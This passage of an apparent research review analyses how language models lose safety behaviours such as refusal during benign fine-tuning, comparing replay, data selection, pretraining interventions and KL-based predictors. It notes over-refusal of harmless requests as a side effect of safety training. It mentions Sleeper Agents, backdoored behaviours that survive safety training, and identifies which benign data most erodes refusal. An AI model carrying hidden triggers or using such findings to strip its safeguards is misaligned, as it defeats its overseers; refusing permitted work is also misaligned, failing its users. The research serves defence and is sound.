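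| Model | Safe response | Before | After | Rise (points) | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.26% | 74.83% | 25.57 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grounded | 28.83% | 58.73% | 29.90 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.87% | 86.50% | 62.63 | 3.02 |
| Mistral-7B | Grounded | 10.54% | 70.10% | 59.56 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.86% | 79.83% | 37.97 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | Grounded | 35.07% | 60.61% | 25.54 | 1.05 |

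Models trained on grounded responses were always safer after fine-tuning than models trained on stock refusals, but they were also safer before it. In Qwen, the harmful-answer rate rose more with grounded responses than with stock refusals. In Mistral, the rises were nearly equal, and only Llama retained safety clearly better with grounded responses. A large part of the advantage therefore comes from a better starting point.

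Some of the paper's other results allow a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues also trained a "delayed" version, with an ordinary sentence before the safe response, and a "deep" version, which used a method to extend safety beyond the first few tokens. For each model, stock and grounded responses had almost the same starting rate in one of these versions.

| Model and version | Stock: before → after | Rise | Grounded: before → after | Rise |
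|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, delayed | 31.04% → 71.29% | 40.25 | 30.62% → 58.99% | 28.37 |
| Mistral-7B, deep | 15.73% → 85.17% | 69.44 | 15.38% → 74.17% | 58.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, delayed | 67.54% → 88.06% | 20.52 | 65.99% → 81.44% | 15.45 |

When starting points were similar, grounded responses lasted better in all three models, by 5 to 12 points. This supports the paper's main claim more strongly than the basic comparison does. The advantage is still modest, since these models later gave harmful answers to 59% to 81% of the prompts.

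The result also held for school maths. After the basic Llama models were trained on that task, the refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with grounded responses.

### Can perplexity predict retention?

Grounded responses differ from stock ones in several ways, so the comparison does not show that likelihood protects them. Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of likelihood in a test on Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe. They sampled 50 responses from it for each prompt, kept the safe ones, and used different rules to choose which of these to train on.

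| Safe response chosen | Before fine-tuning | After | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.81% | 58.63% | 43.82 |
| Random | 11.92% | 60.95% | 49.03 |
| Highest perplexity | 12.88% | 65.82% | 52.94 |

Retention improves as perplexity falls, even though the most likely responses started with the highest harmful-answer rate. All the candidate responses came from the same model, so the test removes many of the differences between stock and grounded responses. But it doesn't control for length, and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

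Across the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared each version's perplexity under the pretrained model with the later rise in its harmfulness score. Within each pairing of a model and a safety dataset, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67, so perplexity accounted for roughly 24% to 45% of the variation. When they pooled the results, the correlation fell to 0.28, and perplexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

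Perplexity does not predict durability well across different models. Grounded responses in Mistral had a perplexity of 2.78, but the model's average harmfulness score rose by 2.28 points on the five-point scale. Stock refusals in Llama had a perplexity of 38.38, yet the score rose by 1.47. A developer could use perplexity to choose between ways of teaching the same model to refuse, but a threshold such as "anything below 5 is durable" would fail.

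Neither correlation shows whether perplexity can rank different behaviours within one model. A fair job reference several paragraphs long could have a much lower perplexity than a five-word admission of ignorance just because most words in a long text are easy to predict. The few words that determine the reference's fairness could still be very unlikely. A valid comparison would measure likelihood only where the safe and unsafe responses diverge.

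### Putting safety data into pretraining

If early exposure protects a behaviour, developers could make safety behaviours more durable by teaching them in pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request. They also turned some of these dialogues into articles about ethics and marked harmful passages with a special tag. Together, these changes reduced the harmful-answer rate on standard tests from 38.8% to 8.4%.

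Benign fine-tuning also did less damage to these models. Maini and colleagues report that when a model learns the warning tag during fine-tuning instead of pretraining, later benign fine-tuning destroys the association. This agrees with the music experiments, and the outcome measured here is safety.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until any safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. All the models then received the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass over a set of school maths problems.

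The models that received safety data from the beginning of pretraining did not clearly do best, as they should have if more safety data always meant better retention. According to the paper's overall summary, it is better to start after 20% to 60% of pretraining, but according to its description of the results after maths training, it is better to start at the beginning or after 20%. Only a start at 20% fits both descriptions.

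In this experiment, starting later meant using less safety data, so timing and amount changed together. The best time to start also depended on how the models generated answers. When Sam and colleagues used a search method that discards possible continuations if the model predicts that the warning tag will follow, starting at the beginning was safest, including after the maths training.

Before any instruction training, the model pretrained only on filtered text was the least safe. Making a harmful concept rare in pretraining therefore does not teach a model how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models without exposure to harmful material don't understand it well enough to refuse.

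Another approach adds regular safety reflections to the pretraining text. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), this reduced harmful completions by the pretrained model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version. These results show that a model can learn the behaviour before alignment training, but not how long it lasts.

The same paper notes that Maini and colleagues' model refused some harmless requests, including one for a nappy advertisement. Tests of retention therefore need to include harmless requests too.

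### An order or a general tendency?

These experiments make it fairly likely that a model keeps a behaviour longer when pretraining supports it. Feng and colleagues changed the exposure directly, and the experiments with safety data in pretraining support the same conclusion. But they all compare different ways of teaching the same thing. None compares how strongly pretraining supports refusal, admitting ignorance, avoiding stereotypes and respecting privacy, and then checks which the model loses first.

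There are also reasons to doubt that such a ranking would work by itself. Like curvature, support in pretraining implies the same order for every fine-tuning task, so it can't explain the reversal between BBQ and ToxiGenQA that Ung and colleagues found. An email that leaves out someone's medical history reads like any other email, so a pretrained model would probably find it quite likely. Yet in some of Goel and colleagues' fine-tunes, this protection of privacy weakened before refusal did.

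Researchers could test the idea on OLMo, because its developers publish the pretraining text as well as the pretrained and aligned models. They would count how often each safety behaviour appears in the text, measure its likelihood at the decisive words, and then fine-tune the aligned model on several unrelated tasks. If pretraining support determines the order of forgetting, the same behaviours should weaken first each time. If support only influences the order, it should improve a forecast that already accounts for the new task, but the order should still vary between tasks.

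## Are rarely exercised norms forgotten sooner?

Whether rarely exercised norms are forgotten sooner depends partly on what "rare" means. An alignment dataset might contain thousands of refusals to explain weapons but only a handful of refusals to help someone trace a former partner who has gone into hiding, and it seems natural to expect the second norm to be forgotten first.

### Three kinds of rarity

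A norm can be rare in at least three places:

- **In alignment training:** few of the examples teach it.
- **In the fine-tuning data:** the new examples seldom or never call for it.
- **In use:** people seldom make requests to which it applies.

How often a deployed model uses a norm has no direct effect on forgetting. Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights, so frequent use doesn't reinforce the norm. Use matters only if the developer later trains on those conversations.

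Rarity in the fine-tuning data can affect forgetting, but it often can't explain the order. For example, a set of maths problems contains no harmful requests, private medical records or unanswerable questions. Refusal, discretion and admitting ignorance are equally absent from it, so their absence can't be why one weakens before another. Rarity in alignment training could still explain the order, because it differs between norms.

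### Two opposed arguments

A norm absent from the fine-tuning data might be forgotten sooner because training does not correct damage to it. If fine-tuning happens to weaken the norm, the training error does not reflect the change, so no gradient restores it.

The two-weight model of refusal shows what a few corrective examples would do. Harmful requests score u + v and should score 1, while harmless ones score u and should score 0. If a share p of the fine-tuning examples are harmful requests with refusals, the error becomes

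p × (1 − u − v)² + (1 − p) × u²

Both weights start at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, as before.

| Share of refusals (p) | Lowest refusal score | Steps until the score is back to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Never |
| 1% | 0.53 | About 810 |
| 5% | 0.59 | About 170 |

With any share above zero, training eventually reaches the right solution, u = 0 and v = 1. A smaller share only slows the repair. But if fine-tuning stopped after 100 steps, the rarer norm would look badly damaged.

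Rarity might instead protect a norm. A norm tied to unusual inputs may share few weights with the new task, in which case fine-tuning would leave it intact even if the training data contains no examples of it.

The two arguments are compatible. Replay repairs damage, which occurs only if the new task interferes with the norm. Experiments can show how much replay and interference each matter in real models.

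### How much replay is enough?

Memories fade when training doesn't refresh them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked documents that a version of the language model OLMo 2 was trained on only once. The detectable effect of a document fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. A test at the end of training would have missed this decline, because early documents were by then about as detectable as later ones. Documents from different points in the run were also learned at different learning rates, so comparing them at a single point can't measure how fast the memory of either fades.

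A little replay can prevent much of this loss. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, mixing in between 0% and 5% of pretraining data. They fitted the results with the formula

final pretraining loss = starting loss + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

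where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of pretraining data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For computer code, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 16 times the size, and it divides the middle term by about 5. The same 1% divides it by about 2 for Wikipedia and 28 for a set of maths problems that differ greatly from the pretraining text.

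These figures measure average loss on general text. A model could forget a norm that appears in one in a million pretraining documents without visibly changing that average, and 1% replay would rarely include that norm.

Alssum and colleagues tested whether replay helps preserve safety behaviour. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 helpful answers to harmless requests that looked dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on maths, film reviews or code, using several continual-learning methods. The table gives harmful-answer rates averaged over three sets of prompts.

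| Method | What it does during fine-tuning | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | Nothing to preserve safety | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | Holds important weights near their old values | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps activations on the new data near those of the aligned model | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would harm stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
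| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Replays safety prompts and matches the aligned model's original output scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The two methods that use stored safety examples did best, and they needed only one for every 20 customer examples. In a harder test, in which a tenth of the maths data was harmful, cutting DER's store from 250 examples to 50 raised the harmful-answer rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' result, in which ten examples were enough to restore refusal.

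Learning without Forgetting shows the model no harmful requests, yet refusal still survived, so lack of practice doesn't by itself destroy a norm. But practice became essential once the new data directly contradicted the norm. When a fifth of the maths data was harmful, the rate of harmful responses jumped to 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting, against 3.5% with DER.

### Which examples to replay

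The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three aligned models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. They selected the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own method. The table shows average harmful-answer rates.

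| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

All three models ended up less safe with random examples from BeaverTails than with no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. Some of the dataset's "safe" answers may also comply with a request in a harmless way, which would train a model to comply.

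Their method selects examples of what the model lacks. It scores each answer by how close its activations lie to those of typical refusals, compared with those of typical harmful answers. For each harmful request, it subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the collection's answer, then keeps the requests with the largest gaps. Part of the improvement comes from considering only refusals of harmful requests. Another method with the same restriction, which balanced the examples across categories of harm, reduced Llama's rate with BeaverTails to 27.89%, less than half the rate with random examples but still higher than with no added examples.

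In a simpler test, the researchers gave every request the same one-sentence refusal. Requests that the model had previously answered harmfully protected it better than requests it already refused, so teaching a missing norm helped more than practising an intact one. But a developer worried about forgetting also needs to protect intact norms that are about to fail. The method would give these a low priority because it examines the model before fine-tuning, when the gap between the model's behaviour and these norms is still close to zero.

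### Does replaying one norm protect others?

If a few refusals about weapons also protected refusals about fraud, rarity within the alignment data would matter much less. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide indirect evidence. They added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 4. (Their abstract mentions 0.05% additional data, but 50 in 20,000 is 0.25%.)

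With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. With 150 examples, it was 1.48 when they were selected at random and 1.32 when equal numbers came from each category of harm. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53. Most of the benefit therefore came from including safety examples at all, and balancing the categories added a little, mainly when examples were scarce. This would be consistent with considerable transfer between categories. However, random samples already contain a mixture of categories. The main model also seems to have had no earlier alignment training, so these figures partly measure learning instead of retention. A direct test would leave one category out of the replay and check whether the model still refused requests in that category.

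Replaying refusals makes a model refuse requests beyond those the replayed examples cover. In Alssum and colleagues' maths test, where a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary SFT. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) separated the effects of two parts of DER, training on the refusals and matching the aligned model's output scores, over three successive tasks. Adding the matching to the refusal training reduced these unnecessary refusals, but it also weakened the protection in a Mistral model.

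This spread suggests that replaying refusals strengthens refusal in general, so it could protect a rare kind of refusal missing from the replayed examples. It is much less likely to protect discretion or fairness, which a model usually exercises while complying. None of these studies measured whether replaying refusals protects those two behaviours.

### Conditional behaviours that survive

Some behaviours last through later training without any practice. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* showed that language models could keep behaviours that researchers had tied to a particular cue, even after safety training.

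Research on fingerprints has since provided many more examples. A fingerprint is a harmless secret question and answer that a developer trains into a model to recognise copies of it later. Ordinary fine-tuning data never contains the question, so a fingerprint is an extreme case of an unexercised behaviour. *OML* (2024) trained different numbers of fingerprints into models, then fine-tuned the models for three passes over Alpaca's 50,000 instructions.

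| Fingerprints planted | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

When there were few fingerprints, nearly all of them survived thousands of updates without practice. A smaller share survived when there were more, perhaps because the fingerprints competed for the same weights or because the models learned each one less firmly.

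Fingerprints seem to survive fine-tuning better when their secret questions are unusual. *UTF* (2024) built fingerprints from tokens that models had hardly seen in training, and these fingerprints survived fine-tuning on four datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fingerprints survived better after training on maths than after training on Alpaca, although the maths dataset was four times the size. It suggests that maths problems interfere less because they resemble the secret questions less. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the fingerprinted models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints, and models with 0.5 billion did slightly worse.

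A safety norm is harder to isolate than a secret question because it has to apply to requests in any wording, many of which look like ordinary instructions. The protection may therefore extend to norms with distinctive triggers, such as refusing to discuss a particular pathogen, but not to norms that apply in everyday text. This would fit the results of Goel and colleagues, whose customer-support fine-tunes damaged discretion but hardly affected refusal.

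### Forgetting what the new data contradicts

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, studied how models forget unsafe examples, rather than safety behaviours, during fine-tuning. They trained an aligned LLaMA-7B on a mixture of unsafe, safe and ordinary examples, then on safe examples alone, and measured how much of each part of the mixture it forgot. Their forgetting rate is the fall in word overlap between the model's output and the text it had learned.

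The model forgot unsafe examples most, even though they made up half of the mixture. After 1,000 steps on non-toxic text, the forgetting rate for toxic examples was around 60%. After training on unbiased answers to BBQ questions instead, it was only around 19%, about the same as for ordinary task examples (20.6%). Toxic examples had the same share of the mixture in both cases, so the difference came from the later data.

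Zhao and colleagues attribute this to meaning, since non-toxic text is the opposite of toxic text, while unbiased answers are merely different from it. Format could also contribute, because the toxic and non-toxic examples came from the same collection of documents, whereas BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions. Either way, the result resembles what Ramasesh and colleagues found in image classifiers, where forgetting is worst when old and new tasks share features but require different outputs. Training on one safety norm also left behaviour governed by another largely unchanged.

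Opposition can't explain why the model still forgot toxic examples more than the others when the later data was itself toxic. Practice might explain part of it, because the model had already trained on safe examples during alignment. But the model also remembered ordinary task examples better than toxic ones, even though it hadn't had that earlier practice with them.

In the experiments on bias, the gap between unsafe and other examples widened with model size, and a GPT-2 model with 334 million parameters showed no gap. Studies of very small models could therefore miss an order of forgetting that exists in larger ones.

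Benign data rarely contradicts a safety norm openly, but it can do so indirectly. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared matched sets of harmless answers that differed in how inclined the aligned model was to refuse the requests. Safety declined more when the helpful answers went against that inclination. All the sets were the same size and none contained refusals, so how rarely the model practised refusing can't explain the difference.

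### Is a small group fragile because it is small?

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, seem at first to support the rarity argument. They fine-tuned an aligned Llama 2 model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data and repeatedly tested it on the examples from its alignment training. They called an example vulnerable if the model answered it safely at the start but harmfully in any later test. Many of the same examples were vulnerable across different fine-tuning tasks, and when the new data was entirely benign. The vulnerable group was much smaller than the rest, and Chen and colleagues argue that the larger group dominated alignment training, so the model learned the smaller one less well.

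The small size of the forgotten group is weak evidence that rarely exercised norms are forgotten sooner, because the researchers defined the group by what the model forgot. If a model forgets a minority of its examples for any reason, the forgotten group will be small. To show that rarity was the cause, they would have to group the examples by topic or norm first, then check whether the model forgot examples from the smaller groups more often.

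Their comparison of sampling methods comes closer to testing whether rarely exercised norms are forgotten sooner. They aligned the model in several ways, fine-tuned it on film reviews with 10% harmful data, and measured how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

| How alignment training chose its examples | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Robust group only | 33.98% |
| Ordinary SFT | 32.87% |
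| Vulnerable group only | 29.26% |
| In inverse proportion to group size | 28.64% |
| Their method without groups | 26.42% |
| Their full method | 20.00% |

Sampling in inverse proportion to group size did no better than ignoring the groups, though it should have solved much of the problem if the vulnerable examples were fragile mainly because there were few of them. (With 1,000 requests, the 2.2-point gap between the two could be chance.) The full method continually shifts the training emphasis to whichever group is doing worse, and also trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights. Its success suggests that how securely a model has learned an example matters more than how many similar examples there are. Chen and colleagues also found that the loss on vulnerable examples rose more steeply when they disturbed the weights.

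*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reached a similar result with image classifiers. Some images were consistently easier to forget than others, and a low-compute measurement early in training predicted which ones. But with total exposure held equal, showing selected images more often never beat showing all images equally often, even when the strength of the preference varied over a 28-fold range.

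### An experiment to separate rarity from interference

The clearest test would vary one norm's share of the alignment data and hold everything else fixed. For example, researchers could align copies of a model on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of discretion, keeping the number of examples for every other norm the same and adding neutral text so that the datasets are equal in size. They would then fine-tune each copy on maths, which hardly affected discretion in Goel and colleagues' experiments, and on customer support data, which damaged it badly.

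If rarity alone matters, copies with fewer examples should lose more after both tasks. If interference alone matters, the loss should depend on the task and not on the number of examples. If rarity makes a norm vulnerable to interference, the number of examples should matter after fine-tuning on customer support but hardly matter after fine-tuning on maths.

The copies would need similar discretion scores before fine-tuning, preferably in log-odds. Otherwise a norm that the model never properly learned could look durable, as rare facts might have in Mousavi and colleagues' experiments. Matching the scores may require repeating the ten examples many times, so another set of copies should train on a few examples as often as others train on varied ones, to separate the effect of practice from that of variety.

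Published experiments have used parts of this design. Feng and colleagues varied the share of a subject in pretraining, but didn't test whether a model followed a norm. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, some repeated ten times as often as others, and then deliberately removed selected facts. Replacing the removal step with ordinary fine-tuning would test accidental forgetting. Ji and colleagues varied the number of safe answers in alignment training, but then trained the models on unsafe answers, which is the strongest possible interference.

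The third outcome looks the most likely. Refusal survived without practice when Alssum and colleagues restrained the model's activations, and fingerprints survived when the new data had little to do with them, so rare use alone probably doesn't make a model forget a norm. A forecaster who knows only that a norm is rarely exercised should therefore test it early, but should check whether the new task interferes with it before predicting that it will be forgotten first.

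## How do the new data and the training method change the outcome?

Suppose the severity of a fine-tuning run and the fragility of a safety behaviour were independent, so that multiplying them gave the amount of that behaviour lost. A harsher run would then increase every loss in proportion, without changing which behaviours were forgotten first.

Ung and colleagues' results don't fit this rule. ToxiGenQA lost 0.16 times as much as BBQ after fine-tuning on ARC, but 2.8 times as much after CommonsenseQA 2.0. A different dataset or training method can therefore change the amount lost, the order of the losses, or both. Most research on these choices measures only the amount lost, usually as a harmful-answer rate.

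### Benign examples that resemble harmful ones

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the benign examples that do the most damage to refusal. They ranked benign examples by how similar their gradients, or their internal representations, were to those of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. When the gradients point in similar directions, training on the benign example also makes the harmful answer more likely. This is called gradient conflict, because it works against alignment training. Fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples did much more damage than fine-tuning on 100 random ones, and about as much as 100 openly harmful ones.

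The resemblance may be more in format than in content. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that the examples selected from Alpaca were mostly lists. They grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples, without using any harmful data, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. This did even more damage than the examples selected for their similarity to harmful ones. Harmful instructions often take the form of numbered steps, which could explain the result. Hsiung and colleagues suggest instead that the model overfits when its training examples are too alike. Testing equally uniform clusters in other formats would help distinguish these explanations.

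In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked examples by gradient size, which also requires no harmful data. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen in three ways. The table gives the rates of harmful answers.

| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
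| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mainly short-answer tasks, for which an aligned model would normally write more. Bach and colleagues suspected that these examples push the model back towards its pretrained state. Their evidence is modest. Larger gradients pointed slightly more towards that state in parts of the last layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but not in the middle layers. Some of the apparent damage could also be a scoring error, since automatic judges sometimes label one-word replies as harmful.

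Lists and one-word answers have little in common, so there may be no single type of benign example that weakens refusal most.

### Similarity to the alignment data

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether refusal is more fragile when the new data resemble the alignment data. They trained three versions of a pretrained Llama-2-7B on ordinary conversations and 5,000 safe responses to harmful prompts. The safety examples were the most similar to the later fine-tuning task in one version, the least similar in another, and random in the third. All three versions initially gave harmful answers about 7% of the time. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rates were 44.67% for the most similar, 41.33% for random and 39.67% for the least similar.

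Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used 300 prompts, so a gap of five points could be chance. But the least similar version did better than the most similar one in all six Alpaca comparisons, which also varied the number of safety examples and the defences used during fine-tuning. The largest gap was about ten points.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak et al., 2025) found the opposite pattern. Of three instruction datasets, ORCA was the most similar to a safety dataset, yet fine-tuning on 15,000 ORCA examples produced a harmful-answer rate of 0%, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. This is weak evidence about similarity because all the similarity scores, measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), were between 0.002 and 0.013. CKA also requires paired examples, and examples from different datasets have no natural pairing.

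Both patterns could still be real if shared features cause forgetting mainly when the outputs differ, as in Ramasesh and colleagues' image classifiers. New examples whose prompts resemble harmful requests might weaken refusal if their answers comply, but strengthen it if their answers are cautious. Neither study separated the similarity of prompts from the similarity of answers.

### Scoring each example by how it moves the weights

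Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured the direction in which each example would move the weights. They first fine-tuned a model on 3,000 harmful examples and recorded the change in its weights as a "danger direction". They obtained a "safety direction" from training on pairs of safer and less safe answers. For each benign example, they calculated the update from a single training step and added up, over the model's weight matrices,

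cosine(update, danger direction) − cosine(update, safety direction)

To test the score, they ranked the examples in Dolly, took 1,000 from each of five risk bands, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each band. The table compares these models' harmful-answer rates with those from bands based on He and colleagues' gradient ranking.

| Predicted risk | Qwen3-8B, new score | Qwen3-8B, gradient ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, new score | Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ranking |
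|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 71.27% | 3.45% | 79.82% | 56.55% |
| Second | 29.45% | 28.91% | 57.27% | 50.36% |
| Middle | 10.18% | 38.73% | 37.45% | 35.64% |
| Fourth | 7.27% | 22.36% | 5.27% | 22.18% |
| Lowest | 2.55% | 15.64% | 4.73% | 16.91% |

The new score put all five bands in the right order in 10 of 12 tests, while the gradient ranking did so in 1 of 6. Answer length may be one reason for the difference. When Wang and colleagues did not adjust for the size of each update, short answers tended to get high scores and the ranking failed.

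Scores calculated with Llama also ordered the bands correctly for Qwen, and vice versa. Scores from LoRA also worked for full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning used a lower learning rate and even its riskiest band produced a harmful-answer rate of only 10.73%. Some of the risk therefore comes from the examples themselves, but the model and training settings strongly affect how much damage the examples do.

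The method also identifies a possible cause of the forgetting. Across three models and two datasets, benign fine-tuning steadily moved the weights in the danger direction and hardly moved them in the safety direction. However, the benign fine-tuning used SFT, as did the training that produced the danger direction, while the safety direction came from a different method. Some of the movement in the danger direction could therefore be typical of SFT in general. Calculating another direction from SFT on refusals of the same harmful prompts would test this.

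The score covers only harmful answers. Predicting which behaviour will be forgotten first would require a comparable direction for each behaviour, such as one obtained by training a model to guess instead of admitting ignorance.

### Can refusal weaken without gradient conflict?

If conflict caused all the damage, removing the conflicting examples would prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. They chose the examples either at random or for least conflict, using He and colleagues' gradient ranking and a second ranking from later research to identify the least conflicting ones. Before fine-tuning, the harmful-answer rate was 6.2% for the standard version and 0% for the other two.

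| Version of Llama | Random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard aligned model | 76.20% | 52.70% | 66.67% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.00% | 54.20% | 61.82% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.40% | 54.55% | 70.61% |

With 256 extra examples, avoiding conflict prevented about 29 of the 83 points of damage. Conflict therefore affects how severe the loss is, but refusal can weaken badly even without strongly conflicting examples. With 10,000 extra examples and the second ranking, the least-conflicting examples did more damage than random ones.

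The rankings measure conflict only at the start of training. Over the 25 updates in these runs, the gradient could have turned towards directions that matter for refusal, as Springer and colleagues predict. The 100 least-conflicting examples may still conflict a little. The experiment shows that the damage doesn't require strong initial conflict, but not that it happened without any conflict.

### KL divergence and total forgetting

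The training method affects forgetting even when the prompts are the same. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or RLVR. When the models performed similarly on the new task, those trained with RLVR had forgotten less. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original model ‖ new model), measured on prompts from the new task.

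To test this more thoroughly, they trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

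A simple example shows why RLVR might change a model less. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. RLVR rewards the model's own correct answers, so it could end up giving A 75% of the time and B 25%. If every SFT example gives the answer B, the model would learn to give B every time. Both models are then always correct, but KL(new ‖ original) is 0.22 for the first and 1.61 for the second. (The paper's theory uses this direction of KL, which also predicted forgetting well in the small network.)

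Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the small network's output probabilities least. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the difference in forgetting comes from which answers the model learns, not from the algorithm.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RLVR causes much less forgetting than SFT. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on three tasks reduced the average score on other tasks by 27.8 to 38.5 points, while RLVR reduced it by at most 3.4. Removing RLVR's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. These results support Elcock and colleagues' finding that RLVR causes less drift than SFT, and suggest that the small KL penalty in their RLVR runs was not the main reason.

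But KL predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. The correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Much of this correlation came from the contrast between SFT and RLVR. Across the 12 SFT runs alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.37. The table shows four of these runs, all trained on the models' own correct answers.

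| Model and new task | KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 | 25.3 |

In Qwen, a KL about 300 times larger came with only 5.5 points more forgetting, and in Llama the task with the larger KL caused less forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results. KL was moderately correlated with forgetting after training on one dataset but often negatively correlated after training on another, though each setting had only six runs. KL may therefore be better for comparing training methods on one task than for comparing tasks.

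### Why one number cannot rank behaviours

KL on the new task is a single number for the whole model, so even if it predicted total forgetting perfectly, it couldn't be used to predict whether refusal, honesty or discretion would be forgotten first. The experiments don't measure the order either. Of Shenfeld and colleagues' six tests of earlier abilities, only TruthfulQA comes close to measuring a safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, but averaged them with tests of other abilities.

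A separate KL for each behaviour would be more informative. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much performance on an old task can fall, based on KL measured on that task's own prompts. For a score between 0 and 1, the limit is

largest possible drop = √(KL / 2)

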